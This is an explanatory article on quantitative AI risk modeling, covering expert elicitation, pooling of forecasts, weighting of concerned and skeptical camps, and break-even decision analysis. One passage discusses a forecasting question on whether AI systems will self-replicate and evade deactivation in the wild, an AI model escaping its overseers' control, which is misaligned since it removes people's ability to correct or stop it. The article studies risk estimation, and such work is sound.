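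Experts estimate these parameters for several levels of AI capability. The modelers describe each level by the hardest task from a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that a hypothetical AI model can reliably solve. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal gang is to write working malware with an AI that can solve a particular coding problem but usually fails on harder ones.

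The elicitation follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert studies the scenario alone and gives estimates with written reasons. The group then discusses them, concentrating on the largest disagreements, and everyone privately makes new estimates. Experts don't have to agree or change their estimates. For every parameter and capability level, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the true value.

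A computer fits a curve to these four numbers. For probabilities it uses a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that can be narrow, wide or lopsided. For attackers or dollars, which have no natural upper limit, it uses a PERT distribution, a stretched version of the Beta with the mean

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

When a fitted curve is lopsided, its mean can differ from the expert's best guess. If the curve for the number of criminal gangs runs from 100 to 900 and peaks at the expert's best guess of 200, its mean is 300, which is 50% higher. Murray and colleagues therefore carry the whole curve through the model instead of multiplying best guesses.

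They do this by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, with every expert equally likely, draws all the parameters from that expert's curves, and calculates the risk.

With nine experts, about a ninth of the runs come entirely from each. The combined results are therefore nine equally large sets, each of which is what the model would produce with one expert alone. For any amount of damage x,

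P(damage > x) = [P₁(damage > x) + P₂(damage > x) + … + P₉(damage > x)] / 9

where P₁ is the probability from the first expert's runs, and so on. This is an equal-weight linear pool of finished results. In the three-step example, with one expert from each camp, half the runs would give 21.6% and half 0.1%, for an average of 10.9%. If the computer picked a new expert for every parameter, the average would be 4.3%.

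The method preserves correlations between experts but captures less of the correlation among one expert's beliefs about different steps. An expert who thinks the two camps equally likely to be right might report a wide range with a mean of 0.35 for every step. Because the computer draws each step independently, her results average 4.3%, although her beliefs imply 10.9%. The questions are conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so she should raise her later answers to 0.53 and 0.59, but that is a lot to expect of someone filling in a spreadsheet. In the discussion of the online post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one of the modelers calls independence a limiting assumption. Copulas, which model dependence between parameters, could relax it, but experts would also have to estimate how strong that dependence is.

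### What happened when experts used it

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated AI's effect for one of them, a ransomware attack by a gang of about ten people on a company with 75 to 250 employees. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

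The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of this difference may arise only because a probability can't exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit. It still affects the result, because one expert with a very high count can pull up the average of the whole panel. In the results from human experts, the mean total risk was above the 75th percentile of the runs.

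In their recorded discussion, the experts disagreed for different reasons at different steps. On the number of attackers, some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier to a career in ransomware, because newcomers have to join an established operation, and one of these, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought people could start on their own with old ransomware code. One of the widest splits over probabilities was about getting the victim to pay, because it was unclear whether an AI that writes good code would also negotiate well. The arguments vary so much from step to step that the nine experts may not have formed camps at all. Drawing one expert at a time doesn't require camps, because it keeps whatever correlation exists between steps, including accidental patterns in a small panel.

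Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges on questions where they were farther from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but was only 0.08 for one expert, so at least some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. Those experts may still be right, but experts' own ranges often won't be wide enough to cover the differences between them.

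For the other eight attacks, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented security experts. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In a separate test, Murray and colleagues found that simulated estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts.

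An earlier SaferAI pilot shows how two groups can come to differ. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked how likely a cybercrime group would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI's help, if its chance without the AI was 25%. The organizers split the experts into two groups for a two-hour online workshop, separating people from the same organization. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the AI would add little because real malware development is messier than the puzzles. For an AI that could solve the second-hardest of five puzzles, three experts in Group A ended at 55% to 60%, and two in Group B ended at 33%. One member of Group A had started at 40% and moved to 55% after a discussion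 scheduled to last five minutes.

The numbers are very small, and the groups may have differed from the outset. Still, the 40% was an intermediate view that was gone by the final estimate. What looks like a camp may partly reflect who happened to be in the same conversation.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later put the same questions to panels of simulated experts. The two human groups had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A panel using GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of the higher group, and one using Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates still. SaferAI's simulated experts, by contrast, had resembled the more conservative humans. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the model moved first-round estimates by 4.8 points, twice as much as changing the expert's persona. After the panelists saw a summary of one another's answers, the persona's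 effect shrank to 0.5 points, but the model's was still 4.4. A modeler who gets all her parameters from one AI system may therefore end up close to one camp's branch without having chosen that camp.

### Building a branch for each camp

SaferAI's sampling doesn't require camps, but grouping experts into worldview branches labels the results, so a reader can see what each side believes and which steps make their results differ. It also lets specialists share the work, since a concerned chip expert and a concerned biologist can each fill in the steps they understand. However, a branch takes more preparation than a list of estimates.

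Both branches must give the probability of the same outcome by the same date. The 2023 camps were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100 but fairly close on the wider set of harms over a thousand years. If one branch used the narrow outcome and the other the wide one, the gap between their probabilities would be a poor measure of the camps' disagreement.

Each parameter needs equally careful wording. In the pilot, Murray and colleagues had to exclude two experts who had misread the question. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware study, their simulated experts estimated surprisingly low ransoms. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel had started from the product of the two, $165,000. The apparent disagreement came from how they read the question, because the GPT-5.1 panel stayed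 within 6% of the human median after Lorenz and Fritz specified that they wanted the amount paid when a victim does pay.

When the camps agree on a step, both branches can use the same value for it. In the four-step model of catastrophe by 2100, the concerned camp gave 88% for the arrival of powerful AI and the skeptics gave 90%. Using 89% for both changes the concerned camp's total from 20.0% to 20.2% and leaves the skeptics' total at 0.12%. The modeler can then ask the experts to focus on the other three steps, which account for nearly all of the disagreement.

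Each branch gets its own value for any number the camps dispute, and its own diagram if they dispute the structure. In a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, the modeler can represent the split by adding one node above all the disputed steps. The node has two states, one for each worldview, and its state sets every disputed parameter at once. Earthquake analysts do something similar with logic trees, which carry alternative models and their weights through a calculation.

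Pooling makes sense within a camp, where people share a broad picture and differ over details. Even there, averaging each step separately would break the correlations between steps. The concerned participants' final forecasts in 2023 also varied so widely that a single averaged set of parameters would describe few of them well. A model can instead draw one member of the camp at a time, just as it would for a whole panel.

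Finally, the camp has to recognize the branch as its own. A SaferAI experiment could serve as a test. To see whether expert review would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert a model with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. One change raised the chance that an attacker could run malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. He objected to the other two as well. He was only one person, and he knew that the model might contain false values, but a modeler could run the same test with each camp. If the skeptics don't notice when someone triples one of their probabilities, the branch probably doesn't represent what they think.

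### What whole branches cost

The most obvious drawback of keeping whole branches is that it takes more of the experts' time. The ransomware model had ten parameters at five capability levels, so each expert had to give 50 estimates of four numbers each, twice, for a total of 400 numbers plus written reasons. Murray and colleagues say that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work. With step-by-step pooling, a modeler can ask each specialist about only one step. Drawing one expert at a time requires every expert to answer every question, including those far outside their field. If two camps have separate diagrams, the modeler needs two models and enough experts to fill in both.

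Sorting people into camps also distorts their views. In 2023, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned camp gave nearly the same final forecasts, yet two branches would separate them and group each with people they agree with less. Someone who expects AI to acquire dangerous goals but trusts people to contain it fits neither branch. Giving every expert a separate branch avoids the sorting but makes the result harder to explain. A compromise is to add a third branch if enough people share a similar mix of views.

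Branches with different diagrams may also cover different events. The concerned camp might list five routes to catastrophe, while the skeptics list only the one they find least implausible. Part of the gap between their results would then come from the routes the skeptics left out. The usual remedy is a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens by an unlisted route. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity and acknowledges that its models don't include every path. Adding 0.1 percentage points for unlisted routes would barely change the concerned camp's 20%, but it would nearly double the skeptics' result, from 0.12% to 0.22%.

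## Where could the weights on the camps come from?

Once a modeler has a result from each camp's branch, she needs one more number to combine them, the mixture weight. If w is the weight on the concerned branch, the linear pool of the camps' final medians from 2023 is

combined risk = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

| Weight on the concerned branch | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 90% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
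| 10% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

Raising the weight on the concerned camp from 50% to 90% doesn't quite double the risk, but lowering it from 50% to 1% cuts the risk more than thirtyfold. The concerned branch contributes more than half of the total risk once its weight passes 0.6%, so a modeler who ignores that camp has to be extremely sure that it is wrong.

### What the weight measures

A weight can be the probability that a camp's model is right, the share of experts who hold the camp's view, or a measure of how much the modeler trusts the camp's forecasts. Suppose a modeler thinks the concerned camp has a 40% chance of being right, a survey finds that 20% of experts belong to it, and a scoring test gives it 10% of the weight. The combined risk is 8.1%, 4.1% or 2.1%, respectively. Only the 8.1% is the modeler's own probability of a catastrophe. The 4.1% is the average of the experts' probabilities,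 if each expert's probability equals their camp's median. The 2.1% is a forecast that is about as reliable as the scoring test used to set the weights.

When every model is partly wrong, it is hard to treat a model's weight as the probability that the model is right, which is what most people would like it to be. In the discussion of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of an AI forecast, one reader takes the reviewer to reject giving probabilities to conflicting models, and finds that odd. Conflicting models can be given probabilities, since rival hypotheses always conflict. The problem is that all of the models may be false. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a 40% chance and another gives it 70%. A mixture with two thirds of the weight on the 40% model and one third on the other gives heads the correct 50% chance. Those weights aren't the probabilities that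 the models are true, because both models are false.

A modeler could redefine "right" as "closer to the truth than the other camp", but the branch results would no longer fit the weights. For example, a best possible risk estimate of 3% would be 25 times the skeptics' figure and about a seventh of the concerned camp's 20%. The concerned camp would be proportionally closer, so the modeler would count it as right and use 20% instead of 3%.

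### Equal weights and headcounts

The simplest choice is to give each branch half the weight. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), simple averages often outperform more complicated weighting schemes, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives one explanation, from the economists Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis. Estimating weights from past data adds error, and if the best weights are close to equal, that error is larger than the gain from better weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two combinations of the same models differ meaningfully only if their weights are surprisingly different.

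The warning against estimating weights from scanty data applies to AI risk too, but the case for equal weights is much weaker. That case is strongest when every model is reasonably competent, because the best weights are then probably not far from equal. When two camps' estimates differ by a factor of 170 and one camp is roughly right, the best weight on the concerned branch is close to 0 or 1.

The result of equal weighting also depends on how many branches the modeler draws. If she splits the skeptics into people who expect slow progress and people who expect good control, and weights the three branches equally, the combined risk falls from 10.1% to 6.7%. If she splits the concerned camp instead, it rises to 13.4%. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which wrote a procedure for using experts in earthquake studies, set conditions for equal weights and included provisions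 for outliers.

Weighting each camp by its number of experts avoids the dependence on branches. SaferAI's method does this implicitly because it draws each expert equally often. A camp with six of the nine experts would supply two thirds of the runs. But the weight then depends on whom the organizers invite, and in the 2023 study the organizers chose an even split.

If camps are weighted by their share of an expert panel, the weights depend on who counts as an expert, even when nobody has balanced the panel on purpose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, required at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab, a safety organization or a government AI agency, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. These criteria are sensible for a study of how severe various harms would be, but weights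 based on them would tend to favor the more worried camps, because someone who thinks AI risk is overblown is less likely to spend years working on it. A panel of superforecasters would probably tilt the other way. Headcounts also treat people who learned the same arguments from the same colleagues as separate votes.

### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke's classical model, from the late 1980s, weights experts by their scores on a test. Each expert answers the questions of interest and also calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon find out. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella*. The answer was 200, while the average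 of the experts' median estimates was 533.

Experts usually give three numbers for each question, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score measures how well they do. If N is the number of questions and s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares in the intervals, the analyst calculates

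T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

The score is the probability that an expert whose percentages are accurate would get a T at least this large by chance. The analyst looks this up in a standard statistical distribution, the chi-square with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*). The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

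Calibration affects an expert's weight far more than information does. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about two true values outside her 90% ranges. Suppose one expert has four outside and another has eight, and that for both, the misses and the hits are evenly balanced between high and low. The first gets a calibration score of 0.62 and the second gets 0.006. Even if the second expert's information score were three times the first's, she would get only about 3% of the weight they share. Poor calibration is common. Cooke and colleagues report that about three quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies would fail the calibration test at the usual 5% level.

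Critics doubted that weights based on one set of questions would help with others. Clemen (2008) raised this issue in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Cooke (2008) agreed that performance beyond the test questions was the most important issue Clemen had raised. In a preliminary analysis, Clemen left out one question at a time and calculated the weights from the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased, since dropping a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

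When Colson and Cooke instead calculated weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later found the same in 42 of 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while calibration on those remaining questions was slightly worse than with equal weights. They also tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts by shuffling each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

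This is good evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, but weaker evidence for any particular set of weights. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues found that only 8 of the 20 experts received any weight when the analysts recalculated the weights with different subsets of the 16 questions. For 7 of those 8, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. A similar range in the weights on two camps would move the risk of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%.

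An AI version of the test could ask about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales, and could score each camp's combined forecasts as if they came from one person. But the answers would probably all depend on the pace of AI progress. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that a shared surprise can make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations, the classical score rejected up to 68% of such experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%, and Calleo's corrected scores removed most of the excess rejections. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can carry more information than about 15 independent questions.

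The validation studies show that experts who do well on some calibration questions tend to do well on others from the same set. A larger problem is that no calibration question about next year resembles human extinction closely enough to show that the skill carries over.

### Updating on near-term forecasts

The modeler can also start with some weights and change them as forecasts come due. Bayes' rule multiplies each camp's weight by the probability the camp gave to what actually happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one:

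new weight on camp 1 = w₁ × p₁ / (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂)

Suppose the camps start with equal weights, and the concerned camp gives some near-term event a 25% chance while the skeptics give it 5%. If the event occurs, the concerned camp's weight rises to 0.125 / 0.15, or 83%. If it doesn't, the weight drops to 44%. With the branch results held fixed, the combined risk rises from 10.1% to 16.7% if the event occurs and falls to 8.9% if it doesn't. If the concerned camp had started with a weight of 1%, the event would raise it only to 4.8%. It would take three such independent events to bring that weight above 50%, and a starting weight of zero would never change.

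The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides real forecasts to try this on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, domain experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025. If the two groups start with equal weights, that one result raises the experts' weight to 79%. The experts also gave higher probabilities to the outcomes on three other AI benchmarks. Across all four, the average probability given to the actual outcome was 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

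If the modeler treats the four results as independent, the experts' weight rises to 98%. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. If she treats them as one piece of evidence whose strength is the geometric mean of the four, the weight is 74%. This choice matters more than any one of the results.

The weights also depend on which questions she selects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in AI, where their forecasts turned out closer to the truth.

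Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, which is the more troubling result for a model of catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different survey, in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Three quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The participants' median forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were almost exactly right, though they underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by nearly half. Good foresight about benchmarks is compatible with a wide range of views about catastrophe, so a modeler should be wary of moving the camps' weights very far on this kind of evidence.

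An event can also change the risk within a branch. One question in the 2023 study was whether evaluators will find that AI can replicate and evade deactivation in the wild. The concerned participant Yael gave this a 31.5% chance and the skeptic Blake gave it 15%. With equal weights, their combined risk of catastrophe is about 11.6%. If the answer is yes, Yael's weight rises to 68% and her estimate of the risk rises from 22.9% to 30.5%, so the combined risk rises to 20.7%. If the answer is no, the combined risk falls to 8.8%. The calculation should include the changes in both the weights and Yael's estimate. This doesn't count the evidence twice, because Yael stated in advance how she would respond to each answer.

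Camps don't always revise as they said they would. Suppose an event happens that the skeptics had given a 5% chance, and they then adopt a new model that would have given it 20%. If the modeler scores their old model, the concerned camp gets 83% of the weight. If she scores the new one, it gets 56%, but the skeptics then receive credit for a forecast they made after learning the answer. But keeping the 83% penalizes the revised branch for a mistake the skeptics may have corrected. One reasonable compromise is to add the revised model as a new branch with a small weight and let it build its own record.

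Such revisions happen quickly, so a view may have changed by the time the question meant to test it resolves. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its panel how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

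### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging applies the same rule to complete models. Each model's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to all the data so far. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest using it to combine AI risk models with different structures or parameters. They note that researchers already use it in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. They think the field should expect to need several models, and that divergence between them is useful because it shows which assumptions matter most.

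Weather models can be tested against new data every day, but there may never be a decisive test of models of AI catastrophe. When the data don't distinguish between the models, the final weights are the same as the starting weights, which have to come from a source other than the data. Even if humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe, the concerned camp's weight would fall only from 50% to 44%.

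More data would bring back the problem of models that are all partly wrong. Suppose we toss the fair coin 100 times and get 50 heads. Bayesian model averaging then puts 99.9% of the weight on the model that gives heads a 40% chance, because 40% is closer to the truth than 70%. The combined forecast is 40%, while a plain average of the two models gives 55%, which is closer to the correct 50%. Bayesian model averaging favors the best single model, which is what we want if one of them is true. If the truth lies between the camps, it can give almost no weight to a model that would have improved the combined forecast.

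### The modeler's stated judgment

A modeler can also choose the weights herself and publish them with her reasons. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report on when "transformative AI", with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, might arrive. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then when someone could afford it. For the first step she used rival hypotheses based on biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes them:

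| Hypothesis about the computation needed | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much as a human brain performs while growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Enough to train a neural network with the brain's processing power (three versions) | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| The same processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| As much as all animal brains performed over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
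| More than any of these | not given | 10% |

The combined model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Cotra chose 2050 as her median and had moved it to 2040 by 2022.

Removing all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the result, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, though many critics attacked the anchors and some were strange. The larger error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, and it turned out to be about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which shortens the time needed for a trillionfold increase from about 22 years to about 12.

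Every anchor relied on that growth rate, so reweighting the anchors could not have corrected it. The same could happen with two camps if both branches use a number that neither camp has questioned.

People still dispute how well the forecast has held up. Astral Codex Ten calls a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible, although in the same year the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for a demanding definition of AGI. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* replies that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. If that is correct, the anchors account for more of the forecast's error than Astral Codex Ten suggests.

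The main objection to stated weights is that the modeler usually has a view of her own. If a member of the concerned camp gives that camp a weight of 80% and a skeptic gives it 5%, they can both calculate correctly from identical branches and still get overall risk estimates of 16% and 1.1%. Publishing the weights doesn't remove this influence, but it lets readers substitute their own or work out what weight would change a decision.

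## Is it better to report both results, and how can anyone decide from them?

A modeler who trusts none of the sources of weights can report the two branch results unweighted, 20% from the concerned camp and 0.12% from the skeptics. Some climate researchers have recommended this practice since the 1990s. But the two results may support opposite actions, so a decision-maker still needs a way to choose.

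### The case against combining

Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Keith therefore rejected the comparison between averaging experts and polling, where a bigger sample brings the average closer to the truth. Suppose fifteen of sixteen scientists expect substantial warming and one expects almost none. An equal-weight average gives the dissenter's view a probability of one in sixteen. Inviting another sixteen people from the majority would halve that probability, even though nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

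Keith had run into real disagreements of this kind in 1995, when he and Granger Morgan asked climate scientists for probability distributions. A 2009 report by the US government's Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) reproduced the answers of 16 experts. All but one broadly agreed on climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the equator and the poles, including whether it would grow or shrink. An analyst could reasonably pool the panel's answers about climate sensitivity, but probably shouldn't pool those about the temperature difference.

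CCSP makes the same distinction in its advice. If the experts' distributions overlap a lot, the choice of weights and formula makes little difference. If they hardly overlap because the experts belong to different schools of thought, it is often best to run the analysis separately for each school instead of hiding their differences. This would apply to the AI camps, since their final forecasts in 2023 didn't overlap at all.

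In a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan went further and said that he generally prefers to show the range of judgments. He noted that when experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent what any of them thinks. He was firmest that analysts should never combine distributions before feeding them into a non-linear model. A chain of multiplied probabilities is one such model. His warning is about averaging before the calculation, so it doesn't rule out a weighted average of whole branches.

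Some evidence also suggests that a consensus summary can hide a wide spread of opinion. CCSP compared the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with interviews of 24 specialists about aerosols, airborne particles that affect how much of the sun's energy the Earth keeps. Thirteen of the 24 gave ranges that extended below the IPCC's, and seven gave ranges that extended above it. CCSP took this as a sign that the IPCC may have been overconfident. The IPCC may instead have weighed the evidence better than some of the specialists did, but a reader who saw only its range would not have known that so many of them thought it too narrow.

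These recommendations come from one circle of researchers, as Morgan was the lead author of the CCSP report and Keith was a co-author. In medical economics, *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* makes the opposite case, arguing that a larger model often needs a single distribution as an input and that treating each expert separately can overwhelm the decision-maker with scenarios. Nine experts and four candidate models would produce 36 results. Two worldview branches are much easier to read, but only because someone has already pooled or sampled the experts within each camp.

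Morgan also cautioned that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Whether people would stop a dangerous AI depends on such behavior. If neither camp can predict the answer, reporting both results shows the disagreement accurately but leaves the decision-maker with two poor forecasts.

Readers may also combine the two results themselves. Ho, Budescu and colleagues note in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that when researchers publish emission scenarios without probabilities, users sometimes pick a few of them or assume that all are equally likely. Someone who weighted the AI camps equally by default would get 10.1%, the equal-weight linear pool, without having considered whether the camps deserve equal weight. Showing two numbers side by side can also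 suggest that experts are evenly divided, although the organizers chose the even split in 2023.

Ho and colleagues responded by asking experts how probable the emissions outcomes were, but for AI that would bring back the problem of finding weights. A more modest remedy is to publish, next to the two results, how many people support each, how the organizers found them, and what the combined risk would be under several weights. Replacing the numbers with words would make matters worse. Morgan describes asking senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency to put numbers on words such as "likely". The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

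### One curve or a family of curves

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the SSHAC report of 1997, use a small example in which a failure rate has two possible values, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose it is the failure rate of a pump, and that the values are 0.1 and 0.01 failures a year (these rates are invented). If the rate stays constant,

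P(failure within t years) = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

Over ten years, the higher rate gives a 63% chance of failure and the lower rate 9.5%. Plotting each rate's chance of failure against time gives a family of two curves. Their weighted mean is a single curve that passes through 31% at ten years.

If a plant has 100 of these pumps, the mean curve gives an expected 31 failures in ten years. Two very different situations would produce that figure. In one, the supplier sells a mixture of 40% bad pumps and 60% good ones, and about 31 of the 100 will fail. In the other, all the pumps share one design, and nobody knows whether it is bad or good. Then either about 63 will fail or about 10, and almost certainly not 31. A plant that can cope with 45 failures is safe with the mixed supplier, but with the shared design it has a 40% chance of more failures than it can handle.

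The two situations also differ in what an engineer can learn. If the first pump survives for ten years, the engineer learns nothing about the next one from a mixed supplier. If the pumps share a design, the first pump's survival lowers the weight on the bad rate from 40% to 21%, and the next pump's chance of failing from 31% to 21%. The engineer can calculate this from the two curves and their weights, but not from the mean curve alone.

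Humanity is more like a single pump. A decision-maker who faces a one-off gamble, trusts the weights and only wants to know the chance of failure can use 31% and ignore the rest. CCSP similarly advises against quoting uncertainty about a probability in most cases. A probability is already a statement of uncertainty, but people who want a range around it tend to imagine a true probability that exists in the world, like last year's rainfall. This fits with CCSP's advice to keep schools of thought apart, because 20% and 0.12% are two groups' probabilities, not two measurements of the same hidden quantity.

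CCSP makes an exception for the probability someone expects to hold after seeing specified new evidence. The crux questions in the 2023 study asked for such estimates. An official who could wait for that evidence would want to know how far it might move each camp.

How much of this detail an analysis should carry is a practical choice. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, described six levels of treatment, numbered from 0 to 5. The AI forecasts can illustrate each:

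| Level | What the analyst reports | With the 2023 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | That a hazard exists | AI could cause an existential catastrophe |
| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | Humanity dies out |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 20%, or 55% from the most worried participant |
| 3 | A best estimate or central value | 2.2%, the median of all 22 |
| 4 | One risk curve from a full probabilistic calculation | 10.1%, the equal-weight mixture |
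| 5 | A family of risk curves with their probabilities | 20% and 0.12%, each with its weight |

A risk curve gives the probability of exceeding each amount of harm. Here there is only one amount, so the curve is a single number. Two unweighted results don't quite fit on the scale, because they have the separate curves of level 5 but not the probabilities. A reader who looks only at the 20% has gone back to level 2.

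The higher levels take more work, and a simple decision may not need them. If a measure is obviously worth its price when the risk is 0.12%, nobody has to work out whether the risk is really 20%.

### The break-even weight

Suppose a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, an arbitrary figure equal to several years of world output. It is considering a measure that would cut the risk of that catastrophe by a fifth and cost $4 trillion, or 0.4% of the loss.

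The concerned camp puts the risk at 20%, so removing a fifth of it is worth 4% of the loss. That is ten times the cost, so this camp would act. The skeptics put the risk at 0.12%, so removing a fifth of it is worth 0.024% of the loss. That is about a seventeenth of the cost, so they would not act.

A decision-maker who maximizes expected value would act if the combined risk is above 2%, because a fifth of 2% is 0.4%. The pooling formula alone could then settle the matter. The equal-weight linear pool is 10.1%, so she acts, and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%, so she doesn't. She can instead keep the branches apart and ask what weight on the concerned branch would make her indifferent:

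break-even weight = (cost − skeptics' benefit) / (concerned camp's benefit − skeptics' benefit)

This is (0.4 − 0.024) / (4 − 0.024), or about 9.5%. She doesn't have to decide whether the concerned camp has a 30% or a 70% chance of being right, since both are well above 9.5%.

The break-even weight also helps with the worry that readers will choose the result they like. An official who quotes 0.12% and rejects the measure is in effect giving the concerned camp less than a 9.5% chance of being right, and a critic can ask why. This won't stop anyone determined to ignore one of the results, but it makes their assumption easy to point out.

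The answer depends on both camps accepting that the measure would remove a fifth of the risk. Many people in the concerned camp doubt that dangerous AI would be easy to control. If they thought the measure would remove only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even weight would rise to 38.5%, so the government would need much more confidence in that camp before following its advice. A branch should therefore include its camp's estimates of both the risk and how much each measure would reduce it.

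Keeping the branches separate also shows how much settling the dispute would be worth. With equal weights, the government would adopt the measure, and learning for certain that the skeptics were right would save it a net 0.376% of the loss. The chance of that is 50%, so the information is worth about 0.19% of the loss. Its value is highest at the break-even weight, where it reaches 0.34%, nearly as much as the measure costs. Real research would be worth less because it rarely gives certainty.

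### When nobody will give a weight

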